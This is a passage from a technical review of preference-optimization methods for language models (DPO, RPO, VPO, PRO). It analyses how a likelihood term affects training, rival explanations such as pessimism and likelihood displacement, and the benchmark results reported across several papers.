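RPO beats DPO in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. On MT-Bench, DPO raised the Mistral model by 2.19 points and the likelihood term added another 0.10. The largest difference on AlpacaEval is 3.7 points on the raw score, or about two standard errors assuming the two win rates are independent. It shrinks to 2.1 points with length control, which suggests that RPO's answers were somewhat longer.

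Two other comparisons give a sense of how much such scores vary for unrelated reasons. The released Zephyr-7b-beta is also a DPO model trained from the same Mistral reference on UltraFeedback, and Liu and colleagues measured its length-controlled win rate at 13.2%. Their own DPO model scored 8 points higher, which is nearly four times the difference between DPO and RPO. Cen and colleagues list the same Mistral reference model, with the same weights, at 5.30 on MT-Bench instead of 5.09. A change of judge or prompt format would affect DPO and RPO alike, so comparisons within one paper are probably more reliable than comparisons across papers. But Liu and colleagues ran DPO and RPO only once each per set-up, with the same random seed, and their paper doesn't show how much a second pair of runs would differ.

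In direct comparisons with DPO, RPO had a win rate of 57.8% on MT-Bench in the Mistral set-up and 52.0% on AlpacaEval, or 51.3% with length control. (The AlpacaEval figures are captioned as Gemma results, but the row label for the 52.0% is Mistral.) The benchmark questions come from a different distribution than the training prompts, so the results at least don't come from fitting the training set.

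### The likelihood curves

Liu and colleagues present the log-probability of preferred responses as direct evidence that RPO reduces overoptimization. During training, it fell substantially under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO in both set-ups. But training on RPO's likelihood term directly raises this log-probability, so the result mainly confirms that the term was strong enough to have an effect. It doesn't show which responses gained the probability that preferred responses lost under DPO.

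The clear separation between the curves is somewhat surprising, because at η = 0.005 the term adds only 1% to DPO's initial push on the preferred response. Small pushes in a consistent direction may add up, particularly if the gradients of the two responses nearly cancel. Alternatively, the code may have multiplied the likelihood loss by 0.005 itself, not by 0.005 times β. In that case, η in the theory's units would be 0.5 for Mistral and 0.1 for Gemma, and the term would add 100% and 20% to the initial push, respectively. The description of the experiments fits either reading. Anyone reproducing the experiments should check this first, because the term's weight in the Mistral set-up differs by a factor of 100 between the two readings.

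### Math and coding

For further tests, Liu and colleagues trained the Gemma model again with other software and a different version of the term. They divided the likelihood loss by the number of tokens, as Pang and colleagues had done, and gave it a coefficient of 0.2. They apparently set β to 0.5, ten times its earlier value.

| | Reference | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
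| ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP with additional tests | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The GSM8K gain of 4.6 points is about 2.4 standard errors, stronger evidence than the chat comparisons provide. DPO alone did not change the GSM8K score, so the entire improvement came with the likelihood term. The two methods scored almost the same on ARC-Challenge and the ordinary MBPP tests. The models answered without worked examples or explicit reasoning steps, so their GSM8K scores aren't comparable with those of Pang and colleagues.

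### VPO when the true reward is known

Cen and colleagues ran some of their experiments on synthetic bandits, whose true rewards they set themselves. In the first, a policy chose among ten arms whose true rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. In the second, the policy saw a random context and chose among 50 actions, and the reward was linear in ten features. The reference policy generated the comparisons and also served as the calibration policy. They averaged the results of each experiment over 50 runs.

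On fixed datasets, both VPO and ordinary maximum likelihood came closer to the optimum as the number of comparisons grew, and VPO was consistently closer. The online version flips the sign of the term. With a well-chosen coefficient, it gave lower regret in the long run but slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds.

These are the only experiments here in which the theory's assumptions about rewards and policies hold, because the policies have a separate parameter per arm or are log-linear. Even so, the fixed-data result doesn't show that the advantage came from pessimism. Cen and colleagues measure distance from the optimum in expected reward minus the KL penalty, with β = 1. In the ten-arm problem, a policy that copies the reference is only about 0.04 below the optimum, while one that always picks the same arm incurs a penalty of about log 10 = 2.3 and is nearly 2 below. With few comparisons,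 maximum likelihood can easily overestimate an arm that happened to win. Almost anything that keeps the policy closer to the reference would then help, including a simple penalty on large rewards. Comparing against such a penalty would have been a stronger test of whether pessimism mattered.

### VPO on multiple-choice questions

In their experiments on language models with fixed data, Cen and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, pairing the correct answer to each training question with each incorrect one. They compared their method with DPO and IPO, a related method that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, and tuned all three on validation data. They trained Flan-T5-XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat for 3,000 steps, measuring accuracy on the 1,172 test questions every 500 steps.

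VPO had the highest accuracy on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. Measuring accuracy throughout training shows this decline, which the single final score used in the chat experiments can miss.

However, the prompt told the model to answer with a single letter, and the calibration policy consisted of the correct letters, so the likelihood term was the standard loss for training a classifier on the right answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it was also a large part of the total loss if the code averages over each batch, as is usual. In that case η = 1, and from the first step the term pushes up the probability of the correct letter more strongly than DPO does. If the code instead sums the loss over the whole dataset, as in the formula, η is thousands of times smaller. The comparison did not include a model trained only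 on the correct letters, so it is hard to tell whether the term stabilized preference learning or largely replaced it.

The comparisons also covered every answer choice and left out only responses that weren't answer letters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overrated responses that look plausible, which are the main concern in chat.

### The same term with the opposite sign

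Cen and colleagues also trained language models with the optimistic version, using comparisons collected during training. They used the rejected responses as the calibration policy, so the term lowered the probability of those responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, a small PaLM 2 model trained this way beat online DPO in direct comparisons, by a larger margin with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.01, although its win rate fluctuated more during training.

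They then ran three rounds on the Mistral reference model that Liu and colleagues had used, with prompts from UltraFeedback and another model as the judge.

| | Length-controlled AlpacaEval: DPO | VPO | MT-Bench: DPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| Round 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| Round 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards VPO. The DPO figures come from another paper, while the VPO figures are for the better of two ways of ranking the new responses. Even so, the differences are small, and VPO does not always do better.

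The largest of these gains are about as large as RPO's gains over DPO, although RPO's term has the opposite sign. Even allowing for the new comparisons that the online learner receives, we can't conclude from an improvement of 0.1 or 0.2 on MT-Bench alone that a policy is pessimistic.

A direct test would evaluate each trained policy under rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well. One could train several reward models with different seeds or architectures, keep those with a preference loss near the minimum, and record the lowest value V that any of them gives to the DPO policy and to the RPO policy. These models would only approximate the confidence set, but the test would measure the worst-case performance that the derivation addresses. One could also leave a known type of bad response out of the comparisons and check whether RPO avoids it more reliably than DPO. Neither Liu and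 colleagues nor Cen and colleagues report such a test. Their language-model experiments compare losses by answer quality, which is more useful to a developer but only weakly tests the theory.

### Released models and software

Meta used the likelihood term in Llama 3, which made it part of a widely known recipe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.2 on the preferred responses and cites Pang and colleagues as the precedent. According to the paper, the term kept the format of the answers intact and stopped preferred responses from becoming less likely. Meta also removed formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses of a pair, and the developers suspected that raising and lowering their probability at the same time made training unstable.

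Some later recipes kept the term. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers. Its developers tried likelihood coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. They didn't try 0, so their tuning doesn't show how much the term helped. They applied it only to preferred responses to avoid making poor ones more likely. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, apparently without the term. The training uses β = 0.5, a fairly strong KL weight, and sums the log-probabilities over each response.

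A textbook and a software library both treat the term as optional. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it with length normalization and notes that developers can add the same term when they train a separate reward model. Swift, a library for training language models, has a setting called rpo_alpha that mixes in some SFT loss to make training more stable. Its documentation also recommends fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. In the GSM8K experiment, this fine-tuning didn't help DPO, and it made no difference when the likelihood term was included.

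### Comparing the coefficients

These coefficients aren't directly comparable, because some recipes sum the likelihood loss over tokens and others divide it by response length. If a recipe with coefficient α divides the likelihood loss by length but sums over tokens in the DPO term, the weight ηβ for a response of T tokens is α/T. The table assumes T = 200, except for ARC-Challenge, where a response is a single letter. It uses the RPO formula as written and assumes length normalization for Llama 3 and Selene Mini.

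| | Coefficient | β | ηβ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 1, divided by length | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral chat | η = 0.005, summed | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma chat | η = 0.005, summed | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, math and coding | 0.2, divided by length | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Cen and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | α = 1, batch average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
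| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.2 | – | 0.001 | – |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | 1 | – | 0.005 | – |

The weights differ by a factor of 2,000, and η by a factor of 500. A coefficient of 1 may be a small correction or the dominant part of the loss, depending on the normalization. If Llama 3's coefficient applied to summed log-probabilities, for instance, its weight would be 0.2 instead of 0.001.

Dividing by length also gives a preferred response of 100 tokens four times as much weight, relative to one of 400 tokens, as it has in the derived loss. Up to an overall factor, this is the same as summing the log-probabilities with a baseline that favours short responses. The coefficient η also varies between prompts, because some call for longer answers than others. The derivation assumes a single penalty coefficient, so it doesn't apply exactly to most of these recipes.

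*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that a coefficient large enough to fully correct DPO's shortcomings makes the likelihood loss dominate the update. With Pang and colleagues' setting and a 200-token solution, the likelihood term outweighs DPO's push on a preferred response only once the model gives the opposite label a probability below η, or 5%. Their result suggests that there is a useful range of coefficients, large enough to have an effect but too small to reduce training to imitation, at least for data with verified answers.

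The name "RPO" also causes confusion when one copies a coefficient. It can mean Regularized Preference Optimization, the method of Liu and colleagues, or Iterative RPO, the reasoning method of Pang and colleagues. The developers of Selene Mini use the second sense when they call a coefficient "RPO α". A third method, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), is also called RPO, but it compares the gap between two implicit rewards with the gap that a separate reward supplies. Its parameter η scales the supplied reward and is unrelated to a likelihood term.

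## 2024–2026: rival explanations of why the term helps

The likelihood term could improve a model for reasons unrelated to a worst-case reward. It might stop preferred responses from becoming less likely, determine something that the DPO loss leaves undetermined, or give the model more good answers to imitate. These explanations often predict the same result, so a higher benchmark score isn't enough to distinguish them.

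### What pessimism predicts

In the linear approximation used earlier for the penalized problem, the penalty subtracts (η/2)u² from a policy's estimated value, where u is the policy's uncertainty norm. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the estimate has a standard error of about u/√N. A learner that picks the highest estimate among many policies tends to pick one with a large error, say k standard errors. The penalty cancels an error of this size if

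(η/2)u² = k·u/√N, which gives η = 2k/(u√N).

If the term helps because of pessimism, the best coefficient should shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. For k = 2.5 and u = 4, the coefficient is 0.125 with 100 comparisons and 0.0125 with 10,000. The benefit should be roughly the size of the error that the penalty removes, k·u/√N, so it should be larger where the comparisons cover the tempting policies poorly, and fade as data accumulates.

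The chat experiments of Liu and colleagues barely test this. Their two set-ups had about 60,000 and 7,000 comparisons but used the same η, although the formula gives a coefficient nearly three times as large for the smaller one. With less data, RPO's lead over DPO was larger on MT-Bench but smaller on AlpacaEval. The two set-ups also used different models.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of preferred responses falls while the preference loss improves. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

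In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. Averaged over ten prompts, the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training was between 0.21 and 0.96, depending on the model and the tokens. When OLMo-1B, a small language model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, so the harmful shift was temporary in this case.

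A toy model shows how this can happen. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector h, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector W. Suppose these vectors are single numbers, with W = 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never, and h starts at 0, so each token has a probability of one third. If W stays fixed, DPO moves h in the direction of W(No) − W(Never) = +1. At h = 1, the probabilities of Yes, No and Never are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss is lower because No has become more likely relative to Never, but both are less likely than before, and most of their probability has moved to Yes.

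Razin and colleagues prove a general version for a single pair. Tokens gain most when their vectors align with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors, and the preferred token does worse the more its vector resembles the rejected one's. Changing the token vectors alone cannot lower the preferred token's probability, so any fall depends on the change in h.

They also derive the effect of a likelihood term. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the network's weights, and let w be the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the opposite label. In the notation used here, the result for one pair and very small training steps is

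d/dt log π(y⁺|x) = β[(w + η)‖g⁺‖² − w g⁺·g⁻].

The preferred response therefore gains probability exactly when

η > w(g⁺·g⁻/‖g⁺‖² − 1).

This threshold depends on how similar the two gradients are and how far training has progressed, but N doesn't appear in it. If the term helps by preventing displacement, there is no reason for the best coefficient to shrink like 1/√N. At the start of training w is 0.5, so η = 0.005 reverses a fall only if g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖² by less than 1%.

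In the toy model, the threshold for η at the start is 1.5. With β = 1 and η = 0.05, the minimizer of the combined loss still gives "Yes" 99% of the probability. With η above 1.5, "No" becomes more likely than before, but "Never" becomes more likely than "No". The model has only one number to adjust, so no value of η both raises the probability of "No" and keeps it above that of "Never". Real networks have far more parameters, but a weaker form of the same conflict can arise when two responses are very similar.

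For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES, the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden vectors minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, but gained probability in the sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

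Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study what happens when training lowers a response's probability. If every response has its own logit, a step of size s against the rejected response raises the logit of each other response by s times its own current probability, so likely responses get a larger boost than unlikely ones. The table shows one step with s = 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
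|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After a push against response 4 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| After a push against response 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the second row, responses 2 and 3 lose almost half their probability to response 1, although neither was pushed down directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common if people or other models wrote the responses in the dataset. It would explain why, in their experiments, every response they tracked became less likely during DPO. The probability goes to whatever the model already favoured, which may be a repeated phrase.

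In the three-response example, DPO did not squeeze c, because the upward push on a and the downward push on b had opposite effects on it. With text, this cancellation holds only up to the first token where the two responses differ. After that, the next token has a different context in each response, so only the downward push acts along the rejected response. The likelihood term pushes up tokens in the context of the preferred response, so it can reduce squeezing along the rejected one only through shared weights.

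Two later papers address the downward push more directly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text, and attributes the push to insufficiently restrained gradients from rejected responses that the model can already tell apart easily. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow along directions of high curvature, and proposes an optimizer that favours flatter regions of the loss. If squeezing is the main problem, such remedies should work at least as well as a likelihood term.

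### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues compared the likelihood term with a change to the data. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model determined which one was preferred.

DPO training meant to make the models safer instead lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers then tried three remedies: a likelihood term, a set of human-labelled answers from many models, and a dataset filtered to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

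| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59 | −48 | Large drop |
| DPO plus the likelihood term | +20 | +29 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +55 | +25 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −46 | −28 | Higher than with the likelihood term |

The likelihood term worked, but filtering worked better, even though preferred responses still became much less likely. A good result therefore does not require keeping them likely. Other refusals presumably gained much of the lost probability. The filtering result counts against the simplest displacement explanation, in which the fall in probability itself does the damage, but it supports the claim that very similar pairs cause harm.

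The most likely of three explanations for the success of filtering is the way similar pairs move a network's shared weights, which the derivation leaves out. Pessimism alone doesn't explain it, because in the linear theory discarding comparisons can only make the value of every policy more uncertain, and this filter discarded 95% of them. Misleading labels probably aren't the reason either, since picking the winner at random whenever both answers were of the same type gave similar results.

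The likelihood term's success here fits every explanation because the preferred responses were mostly refusals. Moving towards them meant staying close to the baseline, protecting the likelihood of preferred responses and imitating safe answers at the same time.

### Restoring the full regularizer

Guo and colleagues blame likelihood underdetermination, the DPO loss's indifference to the absolute probabilities of a pair. Their remedy starts by splitting the loss in two. If u is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss for that pair is

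−log σ(u) = −u/2 + KL(½‖σ(u)) + log 2,

where the KL term is the divergence of a coin with probability σ(u) of heads from a fair coin. The part −u/2 uses the label and rewards a wider gap without limit. The KL term is a regularizer that pulls the gap back towards zero, and it would be the same if the annotator had chosen the other response.

The regularizer needs no labels, so it can also apply to pairs that nobody compared. DPO applies it only to labelled pairs, so it never ties their probabilities to those of other responses. Guo and colleagues prove that including all pairs determines the absolute probabilities, provided that an optimum exists. Every response outside the data then has its probability under the reference policy multiplied by the same factor. Responses that tend to win get a larger factor, and those that tend to lose get a smaller one.

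Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so proximalized preference optimization (PRO) groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so computing it requires no sampling. One version of PRO amounts to DPO with artificial ties between the hyper response and each labelled response. In the three-response example with β = 1 and half the regularizer's weight on labelled responses, PRO gives the policy (0.676, 0.235, 0.089), whereas RPO with the reference policy as its baseline would keep the probability of c at exactly 0.1.

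The labelled responses to a prompt typically have a tiny total probability under a language model, so the hyper response has a probability of almost one under both the trained and the reference policy, and its implicit reward is almost zero. The invented ties therefore pull each labelled response back towards its reference probability. They resist large changes in either direction, unlike the likelihood term, which always pushes preferred responses up.

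PRO doesn't control which unlabelled responses gain probability. Guo and colleagues argue that fixing their total probability stops any one of them from rising without limit, and that most start out extremely unlikely. But a total close to one restricts them very little. In the refusal experiment, the hyper response would contain nearly all the harmful answers the model could write, along with nearly all the other refusals.

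Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Under DPO with β = 0.1, responses grew much longer and the win rate fell sharply as training continued. Under PRO, length and win rate both stayed steady. They also trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β. KTO and NCA score responses separately instead of by their difference. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

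| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7% |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4% |
| PRO | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0% |

All three alternatives beat DPO on MT-Bench and IFEval, which suggests that fixing absolute probabilities matters more there than how a method does it. But KTO and NCA did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. In the dialogue experiment, the average response length under KTO doubled and the win rate fell by 6.6 points, although its loss should not have DPO's blind spot. The main comparisons leave out DPO with a likelihood term, so they don't show whether PRO's regularizer is better.

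Another experiment suggests that scarcer data may need a stronger regularizer, as pessimism would predict. Guo and colleagues labelled single responses as desired or undesired and discarded 99% of the desired ones. PRO's win rate was 6% at a regularizer weight of 2.5 and 57% at 17.5. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 had not solved the problem. However, discarding the responses also made the dataset very unbalanced, which may explain the result.

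Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat a likelihood term as a way to restrict the set of policies, which keeps training from drifting to responses the preference data doesn't cover. They place early stopping in the same category because it limits how far the weights can move. The likelihood term is then one of several restrictions that might work, and a fair test would compare it with a DPO run stopped at its best checkpoint. Their guarantee also requires the restricted set to contain the target policy, so a term that holds the model too close to mediocre answers can rule out the best policy.

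### Extra training on good answers

If the term works only as extra supervised training, it should help most when the preferred responses are correct. The large gain on GSM8K and the small gains in chat broadly fit this.

Imitation alone can't explain the GSM8K result, though, because fine-tuning on the same solutions before DPO didn't help. The supervised loss seems to counteract something that DPO does during training.

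Math problems may also be unusually prone to displacement, because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much of their text. Razin and colleagues show a pair of worked solutions to one word problem among the UltraFeedback pairs with the highest CHES scores for Llama-3-8B. A larger gain in math could therefore come from imitating better answers or from preventing more displacement.

### When preferred responses should become less likely

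A policy can improve while the preferred responses lose probability. By the closed-form solution, the optimal policy raises a response's probability only if

r(x,y) > β log Z(x).

A preferred response only had to beat one other response, which is much easier than having a reward above β log Z. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Then β log Z is s²/(2β) above the mean. If β = s/2, this is one standard deviation, and the better of two random responses falls short of it 71% of the time. If β = s/10, it is five standard deviations, and practically every preferred response should become less likely. Real rewards probably don't follow a normal distribution that far out, but a weak KL penalty generally lets the optimal policy concentrate on a few excellent responses and make merely good ones less likely.

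*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. But preferred responses are the winners of their comparisons, not a random sample, so their average can rise, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled answers.

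Raising the probability of preferred responses can therefore limit how much a model improves. Suppose annotators compare two responses with true rewards 1 and 0, and the model can also write a third, with reward 2, that nobody has compared. The reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 1.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Not compared | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
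| RPO, preferred responses as baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Optimal policy for the true reward | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.36 |

RPO improves on the reference but gives up the best response. A pessimist accepts this tradeoff because the comparisons would look the same if the third response were terrible. In practice, how much the tradeoff hurts depends on how good the reference model is. A strong model trained on comparisons between weaker models' answers may well write better responses than the preferred ones, and a large likelihood coefficient would then make it worse by pulling it towards the data.

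### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations do differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes the data or the baseline.

| Change | Pessimism | Preventing displacement | Fixing absolute probabilities | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many comparisons | Best η halves | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reference samples as baseline | Still helps | Helps only indirectly | Still helps | Little or no help |
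| Similar pairs removed | Term matters more | Term matters less | No clear change | No clear change |

A fair test of the first row would tune η separately on nested subsets of one dataset, with the same model and β. Razin and colleagues come closest to testing the last row, but they compared filtering with the likelihood term and did not combine the two. If adding the term to the loss when training on filtered data brought no further gain, the result would favour displacement over pessimism.

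The synthetic bandit experiments of Cen and colleagues provide some evidence for the middle row, since the term helped there with the reference policy as the baseline. Imitating good answers can't explain this, because the reference policy's choices were no better than average. But a simpler penalty might have helped as much. Repeating the test with a language model would require only one extra set of responses, sampled from the reference model before training.
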